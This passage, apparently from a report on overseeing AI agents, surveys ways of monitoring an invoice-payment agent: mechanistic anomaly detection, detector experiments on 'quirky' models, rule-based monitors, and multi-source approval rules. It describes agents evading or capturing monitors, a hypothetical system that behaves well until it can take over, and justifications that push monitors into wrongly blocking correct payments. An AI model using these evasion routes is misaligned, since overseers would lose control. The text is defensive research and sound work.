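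Regulators rotate their staff so that nobody grows too close to the firms they oversee. Replacing a monitor with another copy of the same model would not help, since every copy would classify the same behavior as normal, but rotating among models with measurably different errors could catch problems that one of them consistently misses.

The governance proposal that carries over most directly is Idowu and colleagues' recommendation that the team that tunes agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. A team that wants its invoice agent to run smoothly has a reason to prefer a monitor that rarely flags anything. If it picks the monitor on that basis, it may well choose the one that shares the most blind spots with the agent, even if neither the team nor either model intends it.

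## Checking the reasons for behavior instead of its appearance

An invoice agent might approve a payment because a clerk confirmed the account, or because it predicts that nobody will check. The log would look the same in both cases, and a monitor that scores the payment or reads the agent's explanation could pass both. But the agent's internal computation differs, and mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect this by checking whether an output has the same internal causes as the agent's outputs on a set of trusted examples.

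Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he now leads. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs don't show it.

### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there or because a robber will alter the cameras or swap in a fake, and the predicted images are identical in each case.

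The owner has a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. In these cases, millions of pixels agree across several camera angles and from one moment to the next. That can't be chance, so something in the model's computation must explain it. Roughly, the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a robber swaps in a fake between two video frames, the image stays the same but this explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did change. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the cameras still show it for the normal reason.

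### How much the normal reasons explain

The formal version starts with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set D, f varies around its average E[f]. Given a new input x*, the monitor has to work out how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

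Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual reasons behind an agent's behavior rather than unusual inputs. An invoice in a new currency has a high surprisal, but it isn't a mechanistic anomaly if the agent checks the account the way it always does. An ordinary invoice is a mechanistic anomaly if the agent approves it for a reason that played no part in the trusted examples.

A real model has many reasons for the same output, and the operator may not know which are bad. Christiano's rule for the simplest case, in which the reasons don't overlap, needs only a number ε that is larger than the combined share of bad reasons on D. A set of reasons S is plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D. The score of a new input is then the worst case over all such sets:

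score(x*) = min over plausibly good S of (share of the effect at x* that S explains)

A low score raises an alarm. Suppose the invoice agent's approvals on trusted payments have three causes:

| Reason for approving the payment | Share of trusted approvals |
|---|---|
| The account matches the one on file | 95% |
| A clerk confirmed the new account by phone | 4.99% |
| An email gave the new account | 0.01% |

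With ε = 0.1%, the first two reasons together are plausibly good, since they explain 99.99% of approvals. A payment that the agent approves only because of an email therefore scores zero, even though nobody labeled email as the bad reason. A payment that a clerk confirmed by phone passes, because every plausibly good set must include phone calls.

However, the result depends on the choice of ε. With ε = 5%, the account on file is a plausibly good explanation by itself, so every phone-confirmed payment raises an alarm. With ε = 0.005%, every plausibly good set must include the email, so the fraud raises no alarm. The rule works only if harmful reasons are rarer in the trusted set than each of the harmless ones, which may not be true for a business with many rare but legitimate procedures.

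### Why this could resist capture

Drift, context and shared training all work by making a harmful action look ordinary, but an action that looks ordinary can still have an unusual cause. If the agent persuades every supplier to re-enter its bank details, payments to changed accounts become common and their surprisal falls. But if the agent's normal reason for approving such a payment is a confirmed phone call, an approval without a call is still an anomaly, however common the payments become. A message that makes a payment look expected doesn't change the explanation found on D either. Checking reasons also doesn't involve a second model whose expectations could match the agent's because of shared training.

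The monitor's reference is the trusted set and the explanation of the agent's behavior on it. This reference can't drift unless someone adds the agent's recent runs to the set. But the agent produces the activations that the monitor examines. It might get a harmful action past the monitor by changing how its reasoning appears in those activations, which would be evasion rather than capture.

### A system that was strategic all along

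In a 2023 interview with ARC researcher Mark Xu, the podcast host Daniel Filan described a system that plans from the beginning to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each day before then, it checks the date and behaves well because it is too early. If the trusted examples end on day 40, the plan was present in all of them, so it isn't obvious that anything on day 50 is anomalous.

Xu replied that a good explanation of the harmless behavior would have to include the date check and its constant result. On day 50 the result changes, the explanation fails, and the monitor raises an alarm without having to predict what the system will do next. Christiano describes a similar hope for a system that is honest only while honesty serves its goal. On the trusted set, its answers vary with its beliefs but its decision to be honest stays fixed, and later that decision varies too.

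Whether this works depends on how detailed the explanation is. Xu acknowledged that a rule of this kind might also raise an alarm the first time a model sees the date 2024. But Filan pointed out that an explanation broad enough to cover a person learning a new board game may also describe day 3 and day 50 in the same way, as a system that waits until it can take over and acts when it can. The right level of detail would have to lie in between, and Xu conceded having no precise notion of a mechanism.

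An explanation can be very detailed without causing many false alarms if new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. Xu estimates that, with a million trusted examples, flagging everything new gives a false alarm rate of around one in a million. That seems optimistic, because the chance that the next case is new is roughly the share of trusted examples whose mechanism occurred only once. If 500 of the million examples each had a mechanism of their own, about 500 in a million later cases would raise a false alarm. The estimate also doesn't apply when circumstances change, which is when a system that has been waiting for an opportunity would act.

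Xu also assumes that the trusted set contains no bad behavior. If the agent was already misbehaving in small ways that nobody noticed, the explanation will include that behavior as normal. Even if the set is clean, the search for an explanation could miss a dormant plan, as David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The search must explain scheming even though it may not affect performance during training, without also trying to explain countless other things that have no effect.

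### A harmless action with a new cause

The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief, or because someone altered the cameras. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever defense is as new to the monitor as tampering, so the monitor may flag both. Christiano considers this a much more serious source of false alarms than a badly chosen ε. The invoice agent would have this problem when it started confirming accounts through the bank's verification service instead of by phone.

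Christiano and Xu propose adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version of the example, the camera and the plate each indicate a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If they were independent, both would indicate one in 25% of cases. Instead, both do in 50%, because a real diamond triggers both. Any good explanation of their agreement on the trusted set therefore has to include the diamond's presence.

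The monitor then checks whether the same link explains why the sensors agree in the new case. After a clever defense it does, since the diamond is there and triggers both sensors. The diamond can be in the vault for any reason, as long as it triggers the sensors in the normal way. After tampering, the sensors agree only because two faults happened together. That was so rare in the trusted examples that a plausibly good explanation can leave it out, so the case gets a low score.

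For a payment, the two sensors might be the supplier's receipt and the bank's record of who owns the account. A new way of verifying accounts would not change the link between them. But the proposal depends on details of how explanations work, and in 2022 Christiano had mostly set it aside until those were settled. A simpler response is to flag every unfamiliar case and have people examine it. Christiano thinks that may be acceptable for catching a deceptive system, although staff would get the most alarms when the business was changing.

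### A harmful action with an ordinary cause

Suppose a fraudster has taken over a supplier's phone line. A clerk calls the number on file, the fraudster confirms the new account, and the agent pays for the same reason it has always paid. The agent has no information that anything is wrong, so nothing in its computation differs from the trusted cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection would miss this payment because it can only catch harm that makes some difference inside the system. The diamond example avoids this problem by assuming a model that predicts the theft and the tampering.

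Careless habits are just as hard to detect. If the agent never compares invoices with delivery records, it will do no damage on a trusted set in which every delivery arrived, and it will use the same mechanism when it later pays for goods that never came. An operator could find this habit by including missing deliveries in the test cases, but would have to think of them first, which is the same problem that lists of known harms have.

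### Defining and finding explanations

Checking the reasons for a network's behavior requires an explanation that a computer can apply to new inputs. In 2022, Christiano identified two core difficulties, defining an explanation and finding one automatically, and thought there was a good chance that the second would prove impossible. Because a mathematical proof is unrealistic for a complex model, ARC looks for weaker arguments. For instance, it may assume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

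In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025, *Competing with sampling*). Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some "mechanistic" estimate can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Such an estimate works from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen, so an agent's good conduct in 100 tests would not by itself count as evidence about the next case.

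Running a network on N sampled inputs is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in N. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method from ARC that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. It sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using as much computation as N samples would need. If this worked on an agent, it might reveal a harmful action too rare to occur in any test.

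But the weights of these networks were random, so there was no learned behavior to explain. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with tiny networks that ARC trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC treated an estimate of a network's performance, derived from its structure, as an explanation of that performance. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, while small commercial language models have billions. ARC has also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and still doesn't fully understand it.

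ARC also hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test. It conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always strictly outperform sampling. If that were true, researchers could simply search for estimates that do. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (December 2026) reported a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. The word still has no formal definition, and the counterexample rules out the simplest way to give it one. It does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues call the result only a small negative update on ARC's agenda.

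Anomaly detection itself has advanced less. Writing in a personal capacity in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is mostly on hold. Winer also sees a problem with studying only a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obscured so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more than its inputs and outputs, so ARC plans to watch structure form during training. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations.

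### Experiments on "quirky" models

Researchers can also skip the explanation and look directly for unusual activations. Some kind of internal monitoring is becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning may miss more.

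In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the research group EleutherAI tested simple internal detectors on models it had trained to behave in two ways. It fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that each mentioned a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the character was named Alice or had an "Alice-like" name. When the character was named Bob or had a "Bob-like" name, they learned to use an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer anyway. The detectors had to identify when a model was using Bob's rule.

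The detectors learned from trusted examples with Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used the hardest quarter and names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. EleutherAI had earlier used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. With more names, detection became harder on several tasks.

Most of the detectors measured how far a new case lay from the trusted ones. One of the simplest, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the activations h at some layer and computes

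d(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary. A shift counts for more in a direction in which trusted examples hardly differ. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbors. Johnston and colleagues also tried features other than raw activations. Attribution features estimate how much each part of the network affected the answer, which is closer to Christiano's idea of a cause. Sparse autoencoders, another source of features, break activations down into a larger number of simpler components.

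The table gives AUROC scores for each task, rounded to two decimals, where 0.5 is chance. It lists the average over all detectors and the best single result:

| Task | Average, Llama | Average, Mistral | Best, Llama | Best, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Addition | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
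| Modular addition | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hemispheres | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Science questions | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic with both models, but on Llama they were close to chance on the other five datasets. Three of those failures mean little, because Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on hemispheres, logical inference or science questions, so there was no anomaly to detect. EleutherAI nevertheless called Llama "unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard, and concluded that models can develop important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect. The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from sentiment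 and city populations. The population data had a flaw, since the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and for none of the hard ones. This can't fully explain the failure, because detectors did well on Mistral with the same data.

Some detectors could also use the unlabeled test cases, as an operator might when reviewing a month of logs. The best of these raised the average to 0.936 on Mistral, but only to 0.791 on Llama. Using several detectors together would probably not have helped much. Scores from different activation-based methods had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases. Attribution scores were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

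### What a name in a prompt can show about strategy

Even on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer, the best detector with access to the test cases could tell them apart on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 when their answers differed. This is the most relevant result for monitoring because mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to distinguish identical outputs produced in different ways.

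But the detector may have been responding to the type of name instead of the reasoning. Mistral had hardly learned Bob's behavior on modular addition, yet detectors still scored very well there, which is hard to explain if they were detecting the faulty rule. The collusion probes that Mohsin and Rahman tested in 2026 had a similar weakness, because much of their success came from recognizing an instruction in the context. A real agent that has decided to divert a payment would have no such name or instruction in its context.

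It's also unclear whether a strategic system would be easier or harder to detect than Bob. Bob follows one fixed rule and does nothing to hide it, so a detector that misses Bob may well miss a system that hides its reasoning. But planning a deception might involve more distinctive computation than using a bad rule of thumb. Johnston and colleagues left this open. They found that a probe modeled on one that had detected "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave on a trigger) worked much less well on their quirky models. Detectors also did worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

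Christiano suggested a more demanding test in 2022, in which the defender must commit to a detector before an attacker decides how to build hidden behavior into the model. For the invoice agent, the test should also vary whether the agent expects anyone to check a payment, and the trusted set should contain only payments that it expected someone to check. Some of the payments that it expected no one to check should be harmless and follow a new procedure. A detector that flagged those as often as the fraudulent ones would have learned to recognize new situations, and its results would reveal little about the agent's reasons.

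## Monitors that use evidence the system does not control

A company can check each payment an agent makes against rules and records that the agent cannot change. Accountants checked payments this way long before AI agents existed. The method rules out capture if the agent has no influence over the evidence. A monitor of the agent's internal computation does not meet this condition, because the agent produces the activations that the monitor examines.

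This follows from the definition of capture. Suppose a monitor's verdict V depends only on the proposed action *a* and a set of records r. Let r(h) be the records under the actual history, and r(h₀) the records that would exist if the agent had kept to the approved way of working. If the agent can't influence the records, the two are the same, so for every action

V(a, r(h)) = V(a, r(h₀))

If a monitor checks an agent's payments against rules and records the agent does not control, the agent's earlier behavior alone cannot get a payment approved. The monitor can still be wrong if someone wrote a bad rule or falsified a record.

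### Written permissions instead of learned habits

Specification-based detection checks a program's behavior against a written description of what the program may do. *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (Ko, 1996) proposed it as an alternative to anomaly detection, which learns a profile from past activity. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt later wrote such descriptions for 15 Unix programs that run with full administrator rights. Their system could detect attacks on previously unknown weaknesses because it looked for any operation that violated the description.

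For the invoice agent, the description might allow a payment only if:

- the account number matches the company's supplier list
- the amount is at most 2% above the purchase order
- the warehouse has recorded the delivery
- for an account that changed in the last 90 days, a clerk has recorded a phone call to the supplier.

A payment to a changed, unverified account fails this rule no matter how common such payments become. The rule also passes the first payment to a new foreign supplier once the records are in order, whereas an anomaly detector would probably flag it. *A New Generic Taxonomy on Hybrid Malware Detection Technique* (2009) lists this as an advantage of specifications, which avoid false alarms about new but legitimate behavior. Their drawback is that they take time to write.

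To enforce some rules, a monitor has to track data through several steps. For example, an agent may upload a harmless status report, then copy a confidential file into the report and run the same upload command again. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, tracks where confidential data have gone, and keeps the result only if the rules allow it. On two benchmarks for coding agents, the monitor blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Its scope excluded attacks that violate no rule about data or access.

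### Separating duties

A fixed rule gives little protection if the agent fills in the fields that the rule checks. If the agent records the phone calls, for example, the last condition in the list only tests whether the agent wrote a note. Companies have long handled the same problem among employees by separating duties, so that whoever enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. An invoice agent should likewise be able to read the supplier list but not edit it.

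The agent shouldn't control the rules either. *ActGov* (2026) lets a language model draft new rules for agents, but no rule takes effect until it has passed formal checks and an administrator has reviewed it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor whose rules can depend on which approvals appear among the recorded events that led to an action. Agents often act on an approval they saw earlier, so *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking authority again when an action takes effect. If the finance department withdrew a confirmation at noon, this check would stop a payment the agent had prepared that morning.

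An agent can also influence records indirectly. The invoice agent that asked every supplier to re-enter its bank details never edited the supplier list, but its requests led to new accounts being entered there, including one that belonged to a stranger. So r(h) and r(h₀) differed. The phone-call requirement would still have stopped the payment, because the agent's requests could not produce a clerk's record of a call.

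### Three judges of one document

Much of the evidence about a payment is in emails and web pages, so a person or a model has to read it. A company might use three models as judges and let them vote, but the value of the vote depends on what they read.

Suppose each source has a 1% chance of wrongly supporting a fraudulent payment and a 1% chance of wrongly contradicting a correct one. Suppose also that the sources err independently and the judges make no mistakes of their own.

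| | Frauds that pass | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges on one source, any number of approvals required | 1% | 1% |
| Three judges on three sources, two approvals required | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three judges on three sources, three approvals required | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Judges who read the same document always agree here, so they act as one judge. If the three judges use separate sources, a fraud gets two approvals only if at least two of the sources are false, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

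Having more judges read the same document reduces errors from misreading. If each judge independently misreads 5% of documents, a majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time. But a false document misleads even judges who read it correctly. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proves more generally that a group of reviewers can be arbitrarily large and still depend on a single shared cause. Adding reviewers while requiring the same number of approvals never helps against such causes, because any group that could wrongly approve an action before can still do so.

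### Twelve monitors and three sources

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) measured which monitors fail together when someone attacks them. In each simulated case, an agent proposed a payment and attached a written justification. Any one of three sources was enough to check the payment: the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal.

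Zanolini used four small open models, one each from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families, with about four to nine billion parameters each. Pairing each model with each source made twelve monitors. Each monitor read the request, the proposed payment, the justification and only its own source, then approved or rejected the payment. After a pilot, Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and success criteria, then ran the main test on 6,560 new cases.

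Some attacks tried to get a fraud approved, and others tried to get a correct payment blocked. The successful fraud attacks all worked through one source and reliably misled only the monitors that read it. This partly follows from the design, since a false invoice can't mislead a monitor that never sees it. The result for the justification, which all twelve monitors read, is more informative. Even when Zanolini searched for persuasive justifications, none got its target model to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used in the search.

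Blocking correct payments was much easier. Some justifications made eight to ten of the twelve monitors reject them, regardless of source. Of 38 blocking texts aimed at one or two model families, all made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments, compared with 17 for Qwen, nine for Llama and none for Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, the effect almost disappeared.

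A rule that only counts votes cannot handle both attacks. A false source can make four monitors approve an incorrect payment, so a safe rule must require at least five approvals. But if a blocking attack makes ten monitors reject a correct payment, only two approvals remain. Zanolini proposes counting sources instead and approving a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different ones. One approval from an invoice reader and one from a portal reader are then enough, but four approvals from invoice readers are not.

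| Rule | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Best vote-counting rule, weighted by accuracy | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 of 12 approvals | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 57.1% | 0% |
| All 12 approvals | 99.3% | 0% |

Nearly all the correct payments in the test were under an attack meant to block them, so these are not ordinary false alarm rates. The gap between the best two rules was 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.8. It was smaller in four further tests that held back all the attacks aimed at one model family, and in three of them it fell below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

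The two-source rule can fail when one source is false, because a single mistaken approval by a monitor on another source lets the fraud through. This happened in about 0.1% of the fraud cases. A stricter version that required two approvals from outside the false source removed those errors but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The failed worst-case test

Zanolini also asked whether any rule could withstand every measured attack. Let M be the set of all monitors, A any set that an attack can get to approve a fraud, and R any set that an attack can get to reject a correct payment. A rule that never fails exists only if, for every such pair,

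A ∪ R ≠ M

To see why, suppose A and R together include every monitor. After the blocking attack on a correct payment, only monitors outside R still approve it, so they are all in A. A fraud attack could produce the same approvals. The rule would then have to accept the correct payment and refuse the fraudulent one based on identical approvals.

The pilot met this condition, but the main test didn't. One blocking text left only two monitors approving, and both read the invoice. A forged invoice could have made the same two monitors approve a fraud. Zanolini reports this as a negative result for the twelve monitors, following the criteria set in advance.

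Adding a rule engine fixed the problem for the measured attacks. The engine was a conventional program that only compared the fields of the payment with the accounting record, so a justification couldn't persuade it. Under the attack that had broken the condition, the engine and the two invoice readers approved the payment, so the approvals came from two sources and the payment went through. Across all the attacks on this larger group, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule.

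A false accounting record would still mislead the engine. If an attacker can falsify b records and persuade every language model, a company needs 2b + 1 rule engines on independent records to keep correct payments moving, so that b + 1 of them still approve. Tolerating one false record takes three engines. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, the engines could do the whole task without language models. Models are useful for evidence that a simple program can't compare, such as a contract clause.

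Zanolini later tested larger models without fixing the criteria in advance. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon approved a fraud only when their own source contained false payment details, and they ignored planted instructions in all but one case. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, rejected 45% of the correct payments when the justification contained an attack, so size alone doesn't make a model resistant. Most of these attacks had been written for the small models, so the good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

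When nobody could persuade the monitors, several vote-counting rules did as well as the two-source rule. Counting sources therefore helps most when some monitors can be persuaded to block payments and others can't. It also helps when monitors are too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30% of correct payments when a line in the invoice email looked like evidence of tampering, while the other three models rejected none. Only monitors that read that email would refuse, so monitors that read the other two sources could still approve the payment.

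### Sources that share an origin

Sources that look separate may depend on the same party. If the supplier's portal automatically updates the accounting system, one false entry reaches both. In the example with three judges on three sources, a rule that requires two approvals would then let 1% of frauds through, as it would with one source.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count independent evidence by asking how many parties an attacker would have to corrupt. For each record i that supports a fact, let D(i) be the set of parties that could each falsify it. The count is

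m = the size of the smallest set X that includes at least one member of every D(i)

Suppose an invoice, a portal entry and an accounting record all give the same account number, but the accounting record is a copy of the portal entry. Someone who controls the supplier's systems can falsify all three, so m = 1. If the bank separately confirms who owns the account, m rises to 2.

Independent evidence is scarce. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organizations under international sanctions. When they counted lists from the same authority or jurisdiction as one source, about three-quarters of the entries had a single source, and only about 15% had three or more. In a sample of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from, but none did when the researchers counted all evidence that depended on GitHub, a code-hosting site, as one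 source.

A bank account number is especially hard to check because often only the supplier provides it. Pandey and colleagues prove that no rule can safely accept a value from a single source that may give false values, since a false value would look the same as the true one. The company needs at least one record that it has a separate reason to trust. Their system pays only if the account is on a list made when the company took on the supplier and the bank confirms that the account belongs to the named payee. Similarly, a clerk who phones the supplier should use the phone number in the original contract, not the one in the email that announces the new account.

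### What rules and records can't settle

These monitors need facts that someone can check. Zanolini expects the results to carry over to refunds, address changes and requests for access, but is less sure about decisions on which competent reviewers may disagree. Specifying everything that is allowed can be impossible even for computer code. *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020) calls a complete specification of legitimate database queries unattainable because people can write the same query in so many ways.

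Rules also go out of date. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) notes that written models of industrial plants are less accurate because equipment ages and manuals contain errors. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that fixed policies dominate in commercial agent systems and become outdated as agents gain new tools. If the company starts confirming accounts through the bank instead of by phone, the invoice rule will block every payment confirmed that way until someone rewrites the rule. A frozen reference also goes out of date, but a rule is easier to correct because a person can change one line without collecting new data.

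A payment can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Suppose a manager orders unnecessary consulting work from a friend's company. The order, invoice and bank account all match, and the consultant delivered a report. Zanolini's monitors would approve the payment because they check only whether it agrees with the request and the evidence. Requiring a second person to approve the order would help only if that person asks whether the company needs the work.

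### Whether people can supply the standard

People therefore still have to write the rules, grant exceptions and judge cases that no rule covers. But their sense of what is normal also changes with experience. In a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this change the normalization of deviance.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* accident. In the years before it, engineers had openly documented erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also reversed the burden of proof, so people who urged caution had to show that a launch was unsafe. On January 27, 1986, engineers at the company that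 made the boosters argued against launching in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. The next day, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, because their organization had gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal. Nobody had to be malicious or knowingly reckless for this to happen. The organization's standard shifted much as a monitor's reference for normal behavior can when it is continually updated with whatever the monitor accepts.

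The same could happen to clerks who oversee an invoice agent. If 50 payments go out without a phone call and all turn out fine, the clerks may conclude that the calls are unnecessary. But 50 harmless payments are consistent with a fraud rate of up to 5.8% (at 95% confidence, if the cases are independent). At that rate, a company that makes 1,000 such payments a year could lose money on 58 of them.

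Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Willison worries that people won't take hidden instructions to agents seriously until an attack causes conspicuous economic harm. Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to companies that develop AI, where a release without an incident can lower the standard of evidence for the next one. They acknowledge they can't prove this is happening, because relaxed procedures could also mean that a company has learned from experience. They suggest checking whether changes to safety policies tend to follow new safety information or moves by competitors.

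Fatigue in a reviewer can look like a shifted standard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can make review reflexive. The paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests fatigue or habit more than a new shared standard. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but a reviewer whose standard has shifted will still approve the wrong payments after resting.

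Sending more cases to people can backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy sends only some actions for review. Although this result comes from a model rather than a study of people, it supports letting rule engines handle routine checks and saving human attention for cases the engines can't decide. But the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that supervisors lose hands-on familiarity with a task as AI takes it over, so clerks who see only exceptions may become worse at judging them.

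### Written limits and fresh reviewers

A company can set limits before it has results to explain away. For example, the finance department could decide that if more than five in 1,000 payments go out without a required phone call in any month, the agent loses its authority to pay accounts whose details have changed. The limit should take effect automatically, because people can document a problem and still carry on, as NASA did when it kept launching shuttles after its engineers had documented O-ring erosion.

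Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules are enough, because organizations can follow every procedure and still drift. Managers can raise a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, and a backlog of blocked payments gives them a reason to. They should have to explain each change in writing, and someone outside the team that benefits from faster payments should approve it. Barkett and colleagues also recommend written answers to safety objections and new evidence of safety before each expansion of a system's use, which would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed.

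Fresh reviewers could help reduce the shift in standards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers, re-examining past decisions, and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the review. A stronger safeguard would hide earlier approvals from the reviewer, since 50 previous approvals are no evidence that the next account belongs to the supplier. The reviewer would still see the order, the bank's confirmation and the record of the phone call.

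There seems to be no direct test of whether earlier approvals influence people who oversee AI agents. Earlier verdicts do influence language models that act as judges, but that is only indirect evidence about people. Hiding earlier approvals from reviewers may achieve little if new reviewers learn the job from colleagues whose standards have already shifted, so they should learn it from the written rules instead.

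A company could run the test itself by giving two groups of clerks the same 100 payments, ten of them to changed accounts that nobody had verified, and showing only one group how colleagues had decided similar cases. If that group approved more of the ten, the earlier approvals would be the likely cause. If both groups approved most of the ten, hiding the earlier approvals would not be enough, and the company would need reviewers from outside the department.
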